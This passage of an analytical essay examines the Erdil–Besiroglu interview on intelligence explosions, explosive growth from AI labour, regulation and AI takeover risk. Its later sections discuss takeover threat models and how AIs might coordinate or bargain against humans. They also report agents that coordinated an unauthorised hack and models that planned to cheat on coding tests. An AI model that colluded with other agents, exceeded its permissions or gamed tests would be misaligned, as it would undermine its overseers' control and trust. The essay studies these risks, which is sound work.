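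Forethought gives reasons why small experiments could be enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also check each design for bugs before running it, stop experiments as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts. But some of these savings would help only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from experiments a thousandth of the size gives research a single boost and doesn't change whether it explodes. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

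Training time could slow the loop too, because the main training of a leading model takes months. Forethought replies that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a lab could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing. If every run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

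A ceiling on speed would also leave room for a lot of progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that a software explosion has about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. They measure those years at the recent pace, which includes growth in computing. That is less progress than the endless doublings of the simple equation, but it would still count as a fast takeoff.

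### Measurements from 2026

AI was already helping researchers by the time of the interview, but accounts differed on how much. Patel quoted a highly paid AI researcher who said that models saved him four to eight hours a week in areas he knew well, and 24 to 36 hours in areas he didn't. Erdil said the data he was seeing didn't show that much acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues have since estimated how strong the loop is. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived. That is about three fifths of the required strength, and the loop seems to be getting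 stronger.

The 9 percent is a rough figure, partly because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a reason to be careful with estimates based on engineers' own reports.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an acceleration that might not last or spread. If low-level code already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, perfecting it can only double its speed, so such improvements would soon run out. AI could also become very good at making algorithms efficient, where a computer can check the result, without improving much at work that is harder to judge. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

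Better estimates depend on figures that only the labs have. AI companies report that AI is speeding up their research, but Tadepalli notes that each publishes different statistics and that it isn't clear whether these are the ones that matter. Favaro and Wright sorted Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but they published only the overall shares. Tadepalli estimates that the most useful figure would be the rate at which AI is becoming more efficient. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion follows in his model, compared with 24 percent for knowing all the other inputs.

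### What Besiroglu conceded

Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027. Besiroglu said the chance would be "quite high." He reasoned that the world wouldn't have much more computing power by then, so AGI could arrive that early only if software had improved a great deal. Patel had assumed that the date of AGI and the chance of an explosion were independent.

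Forethought also expects an explosion to be more likely if AI takes over the research early, for a different reason. Only so many improvements are possible on a given set of chips, and r must eventually fall as researchers approach that limit. The sooner AI takes over, the more improvements will be left for it to find.

The guests' doubts about a software explosion depend partly on their long timelines. If AGI came around 2045, researchers would have had two more decades to use up the easier improvements, and by both Besiroglu's reasoning and Forethought's, a software-only explosion would be less likely. Evidence that AI is gaining abilities with less computing than the guests expected, such as the improvement in software agents since the interview, should make them expect AGI sooner and consider an explosion more likely when it arrives.

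## Why Erdil and Besiroglu still expect explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, yet they told Patel that they expect the whole economy to grow more than 30 percent a year. Both views rest on the idea that growth stalls when only one input multiplies. A software-only explosion would multiply only thinking, but an economy that can build its own workers can multiply all its inputs at once.

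### Labour that an economy can build

Firms can buy more machines and computers, but raising and training more workers takes about twenty years, however much is spent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses this to explain why electricity, cars and computers never pushed growth far above 2 percent a year. Those inventions gave workers better tools but didn't change how many workers there were. If AI could do whole jobs, firms could add labour by buying more machines.

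Erdil roughly estimated for Patel that a 1 percent rise in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capital raises it by about 0.3 percent. These figures are elasticities of output, which are different from the elasticity of substitution.

| Change in inputs | Capital alone | Labour alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 23 percent more output | 52 percent more | 87 percent more |
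| Ten times as much | 2 times the output | 4 times | 7.9 times |

When Patel asked whether China's boom was the same kind of growth, Erdil said it was similar in some ways. China accumulated huge amounts of capital, adopted foreign technology and educated its people, but its labour force didn't multiply. AI would scale up both capital and labour, so the guests treat China as only a partial parallel. The difference matters a lot because, as the table shows, ten times the capital only doubles output when the number of workers stays the same.

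The parallel is closer in China's cities, where the workforce grew roughly fourfold between 1978 and 2012 as farmers moved in. A factory owner in Guangdong could bring in more labour by investing more. Erdil thinks China around 2000 gives a fair picture of how 30 percent growth would feel, though China grew more slowly than he forecasts for AI.

His two elasticities add up to 0.9, which leaves a little for fixed inputs such as land. Without better technology, each doubling of labour and capital would raise output by only 87 percent, and growth would gradually slow. The 2023 paper shows that improving technology can more than make up the difference, so that growth accelerates, if r + d is greater than 1. Here d is the sum of the elasticities for everything the economy can produce, and r is the returns to research. Bloom and colleagues' evidence puts r at about 0.32 for the whole US economy.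 With d at 0.9 the total is 1.22, and d could fall to 0.68 before growth stopped accelerating. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a software-only explosion, because research does not have to drive the acceleration alone.

### What a chip would earn

Besiroglu gave Patel a rough estimate of how fast an AI workforce could multiply, using the example of Nvidia's H100, a chip that costs about $30,000. By some estimates, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as a human brain. If it ran software as good as a brain's, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within a year. An owner who spent the earnings on more chips would double the stock of AI workers about once a year.

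The estimate leaves out the server, network equipment, building and grid connection that a working chip needs, which together might double the cost. Electricity adds relatively little. A chip with its share of the cooling draws around 1.4 kilowatts, or about $1,000 worth of power a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Earnings a year | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
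| Besiroglu's figures | $30,000 | $50,000–100,000 | 4 to 7 months |
| With server, building, grid connection and power | $60,000 | $49,000–99,000 | 7 to 15 months |
| The same, and wages halve | $60,000 | $24,000–49,000 | 15 to 30 months |
| The same, and wages fall 85 percent | $60,000 | $6,500–14,000 | 4 to 9 years |
| Wages hold, but the software needs ten chips per worker | $600,000 | $40,000–90,000 | 7 to 15 years |

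The cost of buildings and power barely weakens the argument. Falling wages and inefficient software could defeat it, because a chip has to earn back its price before it becomes obsolete, usually after about five years. Korinek and Suh estimated that full automation would cut wages by 85 percent. Matching one worker would take ten chips under the higher estimate of the brain's computing, 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the 2023 paper accepts that explosive growth looks unlikely at that level with the prices of the time.

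Other factors missing from the estimate would strengthen Besiroglu's case. A chip can work all 8,760 hours of the year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee. According to the paper, the price of a given amount of computing was also halving about every two and a half years. If AI workers arrive in 2045, even software that would need ten of today's chips might be cheap to run by then. The largest gap is that nobody has the software, and the estimate covers only what would happen after someone wrote it, not when that might happen.

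How far wages fall depends on how much the economy also adds to its buildings and machines. With Erdil's elasticities, ten times as many workers using the same buildings and machines would each earn 60 percent less. If buildings and machines also increased tenfold, wages would fall only about 21 percent. The return on a chip therefore depends on how quickly people can build factories, houses and power lines.

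The paper turns this into a condition for the whole economy. If an AI worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves and invests a fifth of its output, output grows 30 percent a year even if technology never improves. At $60,000 per worker, growth is 11 percent, and at $150,000 it is 6 percent. Western countries have at times saved a fifth of their output, and East Asian countries have saved far more.

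The formula depends on a strong assumption, though, because on the path it describes each AI worker eventually has only about $6,400 worth of other capital to work with. The paper's figures for 2019 imply that an American worker had about $390,000 worth. If every AI worker needed that much, saving a fifth of output would give growth of only about 5.5 percent a year, and saving two fifths would give 11 percent, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

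An AI accountant needs no desk or car, but the economy it serves still needs hospitals and railways. The paper's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 1, and most estimates are lower. A lower elasticity would matter less early on, because the first AI workers could use buildings and machines that now stand idle at night. A burst of very fast growth is therefore more plausible than the full decade of it that Besiroglu's definition requires.

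### Building as a way of inventing

Patel said that today's world differs from that of 1750 mainly because of inventions, and asked Erdil and Besiroglu why brilliant AIs wouldn't simply invent what people would have invented by 2050.

Erdil and Besiroglu think this gets the history of technology wrong. Nobody twenty years ago had a design for the 2025 solar panel. Manufacturers made panels, found ways to make them slightly better and cheaper, sold more, and used what they had learned on the next batch. Economists call this learning by doing. Erdil also cites Edison's light bulb. Heating something until it glows was a simple idea, but Edison had to test many materials to find a filament that lasted. He then had to build power stations and run lines to houses, because almost no home had electricity. Aircraft also had to wait for better ways of working metal.

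The price of solar panels has fallen about 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubled. In an industry growing 3 percent a year, that total takes 23 years to double, so costs fall about 1 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, it doubles every 2.6 years, and costs fall about 8 percent a year. Fast building thus produces fast technical progress without requiring genius. Costs don't fall this steeply with production in every industry, and construction has hardly become more productive in decades.

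For the same reason, they reject Patel's image of a robot city in the desert, "a Shenzhen" of factories that build more factories while the rest of the world carries on as before. Erdil found it far more plausible than a software-only explosion because it scales hardware too, but he thinks a closed economy would be a wasteful way to grow. The city would have to reproduce the entire global supply chain of materials and equipment used in chipmaking. It would also lose the data that comes from wide use, such as people's choices when ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which is better. Erdil expects AI companies to need much more of this kind of data to teach their systems new skills.

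The real Shenzhen supports Erdil's argument. It boomed after 1980 because it was next to Hong Kong and open to foreign investors, imported parts and export markets. But it was also a special zone with looser rules than the rest of China, which points to a weakness in his argument, since the efficient path is available only where governments allow it. If most governments restricted AI, a walled-off industrial zone might be the best option left. Erdil himself expects the regions of fast growth to follow the borders of regulatory jurisdictions.

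### Epoch AI's model of the whole loop

*GATE*, published a month before the interview, combines these pieces into one simulation. Investment buys chips and research, which let AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, which funds more investment. Rapid expansion is expensive in the model, so the economy can't double its chip factories overnight. The user can set how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

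In its default results, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, as economists who doubted the result pointed out in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, is a fiftieth of that. The figure is so high because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of it.

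GATE's default path is almost certainly wrong about 2027, since the world economy is growing about 3 percent a year in 2026. GATE calculates what a benevolent planner would do, and its basic version assumes the planner knows exactly how AI will develop. Real investors don't know whether the next round of spending will automate anything, and they can't collect all the benefits if it does. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which delays investment.

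The model has other gaps. It has no wages, prices or interest rates, so it can't be checked against the markets that Cowen finds so calm. It leaves out the supply of training data, which could make its forecast of automation too fast, and AI's effect on research outside computing, which could make its forecast of growth too slow. Models in which growth comes only from adding workers and machines usually predict that growth levels off after full automation. Epoch AI says it would need to include that wider research to see whether this would really happen.

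*On not feeling the AGI*, a blog post on GATE, objects that leaving out regulation and other legal and social friction removes the questions people most need answered if there is no takeoff. That is a fair criticism of GATE as a forecast, but the model is more useful for showing that 30 percent growth doesn't require a software explosion. Not every model with AI workers reaches such rates. One from RAND, an American policy research institute, estimates that allowing AI to act as autonomous agents, and not just as tools, would add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2025 and 2045.

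### Who would buy it all

Patel asked who would consume the output if the economy grew a hundredfold in a decade or so. Besiroglu answered that average world output is about $10,000 a person, while some people already spend millions and don't seem tired of it. A hundredfold increase would raise the average to $1 million, a level the rich already enjoy. He expects most of the growth to come from new products anyway, just as the Industrial Revolution brought railways and, later, antibiotics as well as more grain and farmhouses.

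That addresses what people would want, but not Moll and Imas's worry about who could afford the goods. Besiroglu thinks wages could stay high for a while and that many Americans would gain through their homes and retirement accounts. Those gains would be very uneven, since the poorer half of American households owns only about 1 percent of the country's shares.

Erdil is impatient with another objection from economists, who ask how much better a haircut, a flight or a restaurant meal could get. He said this objection is about the level of output, while his claim is about the rate of growth. An economy becomes ten times as large in 116 years at 2 percent annual growth, and in nine years at 30 percent. Anyone who thinks a tenfold gain is impossible should therefore expect ordinary growth to stop by about 2140, which economists rarely predict.

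His logic is right, but the objection can be restated as one about speed. At 2 percent annual growth, people have a century to invent the new goods that make a tenfold gain worth having. In his debate with Besiroglu in Asterisk, Clancy listed things that take time however clever people are. Crops have to grow, and diseases have to run their course before anyone knows whether a treatment works. People have only so many hours to watch films. A robot learning a trade with no written data might learn no faster than an apprentice.

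Besiroglu replied that a company with plenty of money could shorten these delays by launching a hundred different rockets at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some of the tests. Clancy found this speculative. He didn't think any one delay would prevent explosive growth, but he expected a "billion little bottlenecks" to do so together.

People may also prefer to deal with other people. Spectators still pay to watch human chess champions, though any laptop plays better, and many patients might insist on a human therapist. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers a case in which this preference keeps a quarter of all tasks human and other goods are poor substitutes for them (an elasticity of substitution of one third). Output still rises eightfold once AI does the other tasks and people move to the human ones. If this takes ten years, output grows 23 percent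 a year.

### Regulation

Both guests consider regulation the best argument against their view. Erdil said the world has a surprising ability to agree not to pursue a technology, as it has with human cloning. He said it wouldn't be unreasonable to put a 10, 15 or 20 percent chance on global rules slowing AI enough to prevent explosive growth. Their paper had rated that outcome "unlikely", which it defines as a 10 to 33 percent chance.

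They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, mainly because the gains would be so large. Erdil argued that people judge how hard it is to deploy a technology from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, none of which would have doubled the economy. A country that held back on AI would see its rivals become richer and better armed. If countries with a third of world output let AI grow their economies 30 percent a year while the others stayed at 2 percent, world growth would start at about 11 percent and reach 26 percent after ten years, because the fast countries would by then produce most of the output. Regulation that only some countries adopt would therefore delay explosive growth but not prevent it.

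The paper's historical evidence is weaker. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machinery, but smugglers defeated the policy. That policy was meant to keep the machines from other countries, and British mills were free to use them. The rules that might hold back AI would limit its use at home, as laws that let only licensed doctors prescribe do, and such rules often last for generations.

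Erdil and Besiroglu also expect AI to spread despite treaties, as nuclear weapons did, rather than be stifled by regulation, as nuclear power was. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test. Similarly imperfect control of AI would still considerably slow growth.

Besiroglu also argues that enforcement will get harder as training gets cheaper. In 2023 he estimated that the cost of training a given model fell about 60 percent a year, which would cut a $100 million run to about $10,000 within a decade. This makes it hard to stop people from having AI, but governments could still limit its use, because an economy of AI workers needs millions of chips in large buildings with their own power lines, which officials can easily find.

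The paper rates five objections as "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, AI too unreliable to trust, and statistics that fail to record the growth. If each had a 20 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be only about a third. But Erdil and Besiroglu think that these objections, like Moll and Imas's five conditions, tend to be true or false together. They concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if human-level AI arrives this century. They were less cautious when they spoke to Patel.

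### Power, packaging and memory in 2026

In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu set three tests for any claim that a scarce resource will stop growth. The economy must depend on the resource, advanced technology must be unable to replace it, and even a huge effort must fail to raise its supply about tenfold. By these tests, neither land nor energy would stop growth early. The paper estimates that people have built on between 1 and 2 percent of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. If land allowed output to grow a hundredfold, the economy could grow 30 percent a year for more than 17 years before reaching that limit.

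The shortages of 2026 are different. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Their growth is limited by slow grid connections and by shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can now carry.

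None of these passes Besiroglu's last test, because manufacturers and utilities can eventually make ten times as much of all of them. But the test doesn't measure how quickly they can do so, and 30 percent growth depends on speed. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026), so the IEA's forecast implies growth of about 16 percent a year. At that pace a tenfold increase takes 16 years. Erdil criticises economists for answering a question about rates with a fact about levels, and the guests are open to the same criticism here.

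Better chips would relieve some of the pressure. If they did a third more computing per unit of power each year, total computing would grow more than 50 percent a year on the same electricity. Chip sales have grown even faster. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). An industry can evidently expand as fast as the payback estimate requires, at least while it is small.

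Part of that expansion comes at the expense of other goods. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14 percent, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). When one sector doubles by outbidding others for parts, the economy grows by much less. Explosive growth would also require many more memory factories, which take years to build.

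The agency attributes about three quarters of the extra electricity to AI. That would power some 30 million chips like the H100. Besiroglu assumes one chip per AI worker, which would mean 30 million AI workers, compared with 3.7 billion human ones. So even with brain-like software, the power supply would make 30 percent growth by 2030 very hard to reach. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect that software around 2040 or 2045, by which time utilities will have had two decades to build. The shortages are therefore a stronger objection to the dates in *AI 2027* than to theirs.

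### Where they part from Cowen

Besiroglu told Patel that he agrees with Cowen about bottlenecks, and that Cowen should take them even more seriously, but he rejects Cowen's conclusion. Erdil, Besiroglu and Cowen all think that a large increase in clever reasoning would do little by itself. They disagree about whether people must remain a scarce input.

Cowen sees AI as something people work with, so he thinks output can't run far ahead of the slowest person involved. Erdil and Besiroglu think that description fits AI only until it can do the whole job. Patel suggested that people might then contribute nothing to a firm run by AI, or even get in its way, and Besiroglu asked why the firm would keep them involved if so.

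A competitive firm wouldn't keep people in the loop if they weren't useful. Cowen's case rests on the parts of the economy where the law, or the wishes of patients, parents and voters, would keep them there anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that these exist but doubt that they are large or lasting enough to prevent explosive growth.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes a "slow" takeoff that matches the two guests' views fairly well, except for its date. In this scenario, AI must automate physical production as well as thought before the feedback loop starts, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She contrasts this with the view that there will be no takeoff, and links to Cowen's half-point estimate as an example.

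The choice between the two forecasts depends heavily on how long automation takes. In the paper's scenario where humans still do a quarter of all tasks, output rises eightfold. If that took the 30 years Cowen allows for replacing slow institutions, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. That is fourteen times his forecast but less than a quarter of Erdil and Besiroglu's.

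## What gradual growth would mean for the risk of AI takeover

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI systems to eventually do most of the world's work. Patel spent about 15 minutes of their interview asking whether those systems might take over, gaining lasting control of governments and resources whether or not people agreed. Both think this is unlikely. Erdil's main reason is that he can't imagine today's AIs doing it, and both also expect AI to gain power through ordinary jobs and markets.

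### AI inside the existing economy

Patel passed on a question from Kokotajlo about when robots and AI systems would have more physical power than people. Erdil replied that Kokotajlo was imagining a separate AI economy, probably because he believes in a software-only intelligence explosion. Besiroglu thinks AI will do better by using existing human supply chains and markets than by starting over on an island or in the desert factory city Patel suggested.

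On this view, AI starts as a small part of the workforce and grows, possibly quickly. Suppose AI does 1 percent of all work, human labour stays constant and the AI workforce doubles every year, in line with Besiroglu's estimate for chips. AI would then do half of all work after less than seven years and 99 percent after about thirteen. If the AI workforce doubled every 2.6 years, which corresponds to 30 percent annual growth, reaching those shares would take about 18 and 35 years.

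Erdil thinks AIs that develop under human norms and laws will have reasons to keep following them. The rules that protect people's property also help AIs trade with one another, so AIs would lose something by breaking them. They would also gain little, because by then they would already receive almost all of the income. If they received 95 percent, seizing the rest would make them only about 5 percent richer.

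Barnett, their co-founder, expects the same even of AIs whose goals conflict with ours. In his *Quick takes*, he predicts that they will seek legal rights, get jobs and trade. Guive Assadi goes further in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) and proposes giving AIs property rights so that they come to depend on the property system. An AI that saw other AIs rob humans might then fear being robbed next.

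That fear is plausible, but states have often robbed one group while protecting everyone else's property. In the nineteenth century the United States took most of the land of Native Americans, and its own citizens still trusted their title deeds. AIs could just as easily take people's property while respecting each other's.

### Guatemala, Sentinel Island and the East India Company

Erdil also argued that we can't predict what the stronger side will do just from how much stronger it is. The United States could easily invade Guatemala or Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants reject all contact, but it doesn't.

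Both examples are less reassuring than he suggests. In 1954 the CIA organised a coup against Guatemala's elected president, whose land reform had taken property from an American fruit company. The United States got its way without conquering the country. The Sentinelese live undisturbed largely because India, which owns the island, forbids anyone to approach it. Their neighbours, the Great Andamanese, numbered several thousand when Britain colonised their islands in 1858, and a few dozen remain.

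Patel gave two examples of conquest following integration. The Spanish relied on local labour to mine silver in the Americas. The East India Company traded in India for about 150 years before it won control of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes, and the company went on to rule much of India with armies made up mostly of Indian soldiers. Patel pointed out that the company could have kept trading instead.

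Erdil accepted that such cases were relevant. They show that joining an economy can be a way of taking it over, so his first premise isn't enough to support his argument on its own. They do less to weaken his claim that AIs would gain little from a takeover. Bengal's taxes were worth an enormous amount to a trading company, whereas the AIs he describes would already be earning nearly all income.

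Mowshowitz disputes this second claim in *You Better Mechanize*. He asks why AIs that control most of the economy wouldn't take the rest too, and why they would keep supplying the public goods that people need to survive. Even a small gain is worth taking if the effort and risk are smaller still, and overpowering people would become easier as the AIs grew stronger. An AI might also harm people without wanting their property, for instance by using land or polluting air they depend on.

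### Whether AIs would act together

Erdil conceded that if AIs ran most of the economy and somehow coordinated on a goal of taking over, they could probably do it. He doubted that they would coordinate, because "all AIs" may not be a natural group, and compared them to young people, who don't band together either.

Patel answered that AIs are often copies of one another and can deal with each other more easily than with humans. He also cited Kokotajlo's point that conquerors don't need to be united. In 1520 Hernán Cortés had to break off his campaign against the Aztecs to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him. He won, recruited many of its soldiers and took the Aztec capital the next year.

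*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 many OpenAI agents, without permission, coordinated a hack lasting several days through a shared message board. Cotra, quoted in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026), said that agents often wanted to help their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own task.

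This considerably weakens Erdil's comparison with young people. But the agents were working on the same kind of test, and AIs employed by thousands of rival firms would have less in common. Cotra judged the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover, by a route that starts with the AI company and doesn't require AIs across the economy to cooperate.

### Bargaining with a stronger party

Besiroglu mainly argued that conflicting goals aren't enough to cause a war. War destroys things both sides want, so each side can usually do better by settling. He said war also takes something else, such as a mistaken view of the other side's strength or sacred land that neither side will trade.

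The theory behind this is the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein applies to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose AIs and humans are dividing a fixed stock of resources, the AIs would win a war with probability p, and war would destroy a share d of the resources. The AIs can then expect a share p(1−d) from fighting, and humans can expect (1−p)(1−d). Both prefer peace if it gives each side more than it expects from war.

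| AIs' chance of winning | Share that war would destroy | Share humans could get in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 40 to 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 20 percent | 8 to 28 percent |
| 99 percent | 20 percent | 1 to 21 percent |
| 99 percent | 2 percent | 1 to 3 percent |

A peaceful deal is always possible here, but it becomes a bad one for humans as the AIs grow stronger. Patel made this objection without numbers. He said people might look at the odds and accept "meager concessions", and that this would still be a takeover. He compared it to the deals Britain imposed on China after the Opium Wars, which may have been better for China than more fighting but were worse than never having met the British.

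Besiroglu thinks a peaceful outcome of this kind is much less worrying, because people would gain access to a far larger economy. Three percent of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would be three times what the world now produces. That would be plenty if the share included enough farmland, clean water and energy, and the AIs kept to the deal.

Goldstein doubts that they would. A side that is getting stronger can demand new terms later, so the other side may prefer to fight early. A deal that lets people switch AIs off, or lets AIs improve themselves, would change the balance of power directly, so neither side could easily compromise on it. He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and no such war has happened.

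Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties can still bargain reliably if power shifts continuously. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous cases. Slow growth therefore makes war less likely, but it doesn't stop humans' share from shrinking at each new negotiation.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) offers a more hopeful model, in which even an all-powerful AI would rather tax people than rob them, because people who are robbed have little reason to produce the next year. Suppose robbery brings the AI 100 units now and 10 a year afterwards, while a tax brings 40 every year. The AI will choose the tax if it values a unit next year at least two thirds as much as a unit today.

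The model depends on people producing something worth taxing. If the AI could use the land and machines it seized to make 50 units a year itself, it would always gain more from robbery than from taxation. Thompson expects people to keep a role because the AI has better uses for its time, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect firms to build as many AI workers as they want. They told Patel that wages will eventually fall and that people will live mainly on the capital they own. People's safety would then depend heavily on AIs respecting their property, but Mowshowitz thinks that property would be taken or lose its value.

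### Why the guests reject the usual alignment argument

Erdil thought the strongest reason not to expect a takeover was how AIs already behave. He said people assume that more training and greater intelligence will make AIs turn against us, but that he sees no evidence for it.

Patel mentioned an OpenAI paper in which models given a coding problem planned in their reasoning to cheat on the tests. Erdil asked what students would do if a school printed the answers on the back of the exam. The comparison makes cheating look less alien, but it doesn't make AIs look safe because, as Patel said, beings that behave like humans include Cortés.

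Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which gave people desires that nobody could have predicted. The Mechanize founders answer that evolution can change a brain only through genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They say this makes the result much more predictable, just as a child's upbringing predicts what the child will consider wrong.

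They also reject the idea that engineers will get only one try. Cars and planes became safer as manufacturers found and fixed faults, and AI models have become far more obedient in the same way. They argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare AI at this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer anyone.

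This is a good argument if the middle stage is long and the faults are visible. It is weaker for an AI that behaves well while people can still correct it and badly afterwards. The founders answer that we could suspect any friendly colleague of the same thing, and that the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. But a colleague has no prospect of becoming more powerful than the whole office, so people don't need to be as careful about her.

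Part of the disagreement is about values. Erdil said he would be surprised if people like us still made all the important decisions in a million years, even without AI. He agreed with the economist Robin Hanson that much of what people fear about AI is simply fast change. Patel replied that AI might also change the direction things take, and Erdil said he had never seen a good argument for that. Mowshowitz objects that the guests seem happy to hand AIs almost all real resources and control of the future. A gradual transition won't reassure someone who objects to that outcome.

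### Steering the far future, and the price of delay

Patel asked whether people today could at least influence the future's values. Some people who worry about AI expect a lock-in, in which whoever controls the first very powerful AI fixes values for millions of years. Erdil said nothing like this has ever happened, and Besiroglu noted that even digital information doesn't last, since web links soon stop working.

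They think economic conditions shape values more than campaigners do. Patel credited British abolitionists with ending slavery, while Erdil credited the Industrial Revolution, which he said made slavery inefficient. Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. But American slavery was highly profitable until the Civil War, partly because of demand for cotton from industrial mills. The Southern states fought to keep it, so American abolition is a poor example of economic forces ending slavery on their own.

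Erdil advised concentrating on the near future, training today's AIs to dislike suffering, and building better institutions that can respond later. He distrusts detailed plans. Before the Second World War, he said, the British government expected more casualties from bombing in the first few weeks than the country suffered in all six years. But the same fear led Britain to build radar stations and fighter aircraft, which helped keep casualties below the forecast.

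He also argued that slowing AI down would be terrible because each year of delay might lead to the deaths of 100 million people alive today, and perhaps as many as 200 million. About 60 million people, or 0.7 percent of the world's population, die each year from all causes, so both figures are too high even if AI could prevent every death. If a year's delay cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would prevent more deaths than it caused on average, even counting only people alive now.

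The guests doubt that delay would reduce the risk at all. Erdil said that researchers who had stopped scaling in 2016 and worked on alignment with that year's computers would have learned almost nothing useful. That's probably true, but researchers who paused now would have capable models to study, which didn't exist in 2016.

### An arms race

If AI brings explosive growth, countries may race for it. Patel asked whether a lead of six months or a year could let one country defeat another, perhaps with swarms of tiny drones. Erdil expected some racing but doubted that a year's lead would make anyone confident enough to attack. Even with 1990 technology, China might have enough nuclear missiles to deter an enemy, and so might Russia with technology from 1970 or 1980.

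Mowshowitz calls it crazy to think that a year's lead wouldn't matter in an economy growing 30 percent a year. A year of such growth equals about nine years at 3 percent. The 35 years between China in 1990 and China in 2025 therefore correspond to a lead of about four years at 30 percent growth, so Erdil's example covers a one-year lead. But the example depends on weapons improving about as fast as output and on no new technology being able to find or stop the missiles.

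Cotra traces the strong disagreement about this to whether a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons. If it did, the first country to build AGI probably could impose its will on the others. Erdil and Besiroglu rule out such a lead because they think new weapons require factories, materials and experience as well as clever designs.

### What depends on slow progress

Slow progress could mean that human-level AI arrives late, or that it then takes a long time to become far more powerful. The integrated economy, safety by trial and error, and nuclear deterrence depend mainly on the second. AGI could arrive in 2030 without undermining them if AI still needed a decade to spread, but they could fail even with AGI in 2045 if one company's AI then improved a thousandfold in a few months.

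Besiroglu conceded that AGI in 2027 would make a software-only explosion quite likely. The guests also said that their doubts about influencing the future depend on power being spread across many firms, and Erdil agreed that a software explosion would change that.

Some people who take the risk seriously agree that spreading power helps. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic arguments rely on AIs that can take over very easily and in many different ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Patel in another episode that when power is widely distributed, an AI's choice about whether to attempt a takeover becomes much more complicated, because it must weigh its chance of success against what it could get by cooperating.

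Other premises don't depend on the speed of growth. AIs that earned nearly all income would gain little from robbing people, however quickly they reached that position. The evidence about current AIs' preferences and Besiroglu's point that war wastes resources are equally strong or weak at any speed. Erdil's concession that coordinated AIs could take over also applies to slow growth, since his forecast ends with AIs doing most of the work.

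Mowshowitz grants that accelerating practical automation, as Mechanize does, could make sense if superintelligence is far off, but thinks it leaves less time to prepare if superintelligence is near. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom he quotes, expected autonomy to be the last part of AGI to arrive, and Mechanize's business is teaching AI to work autonomously.

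## How the interviews weighed against the fast-takeoff episodes

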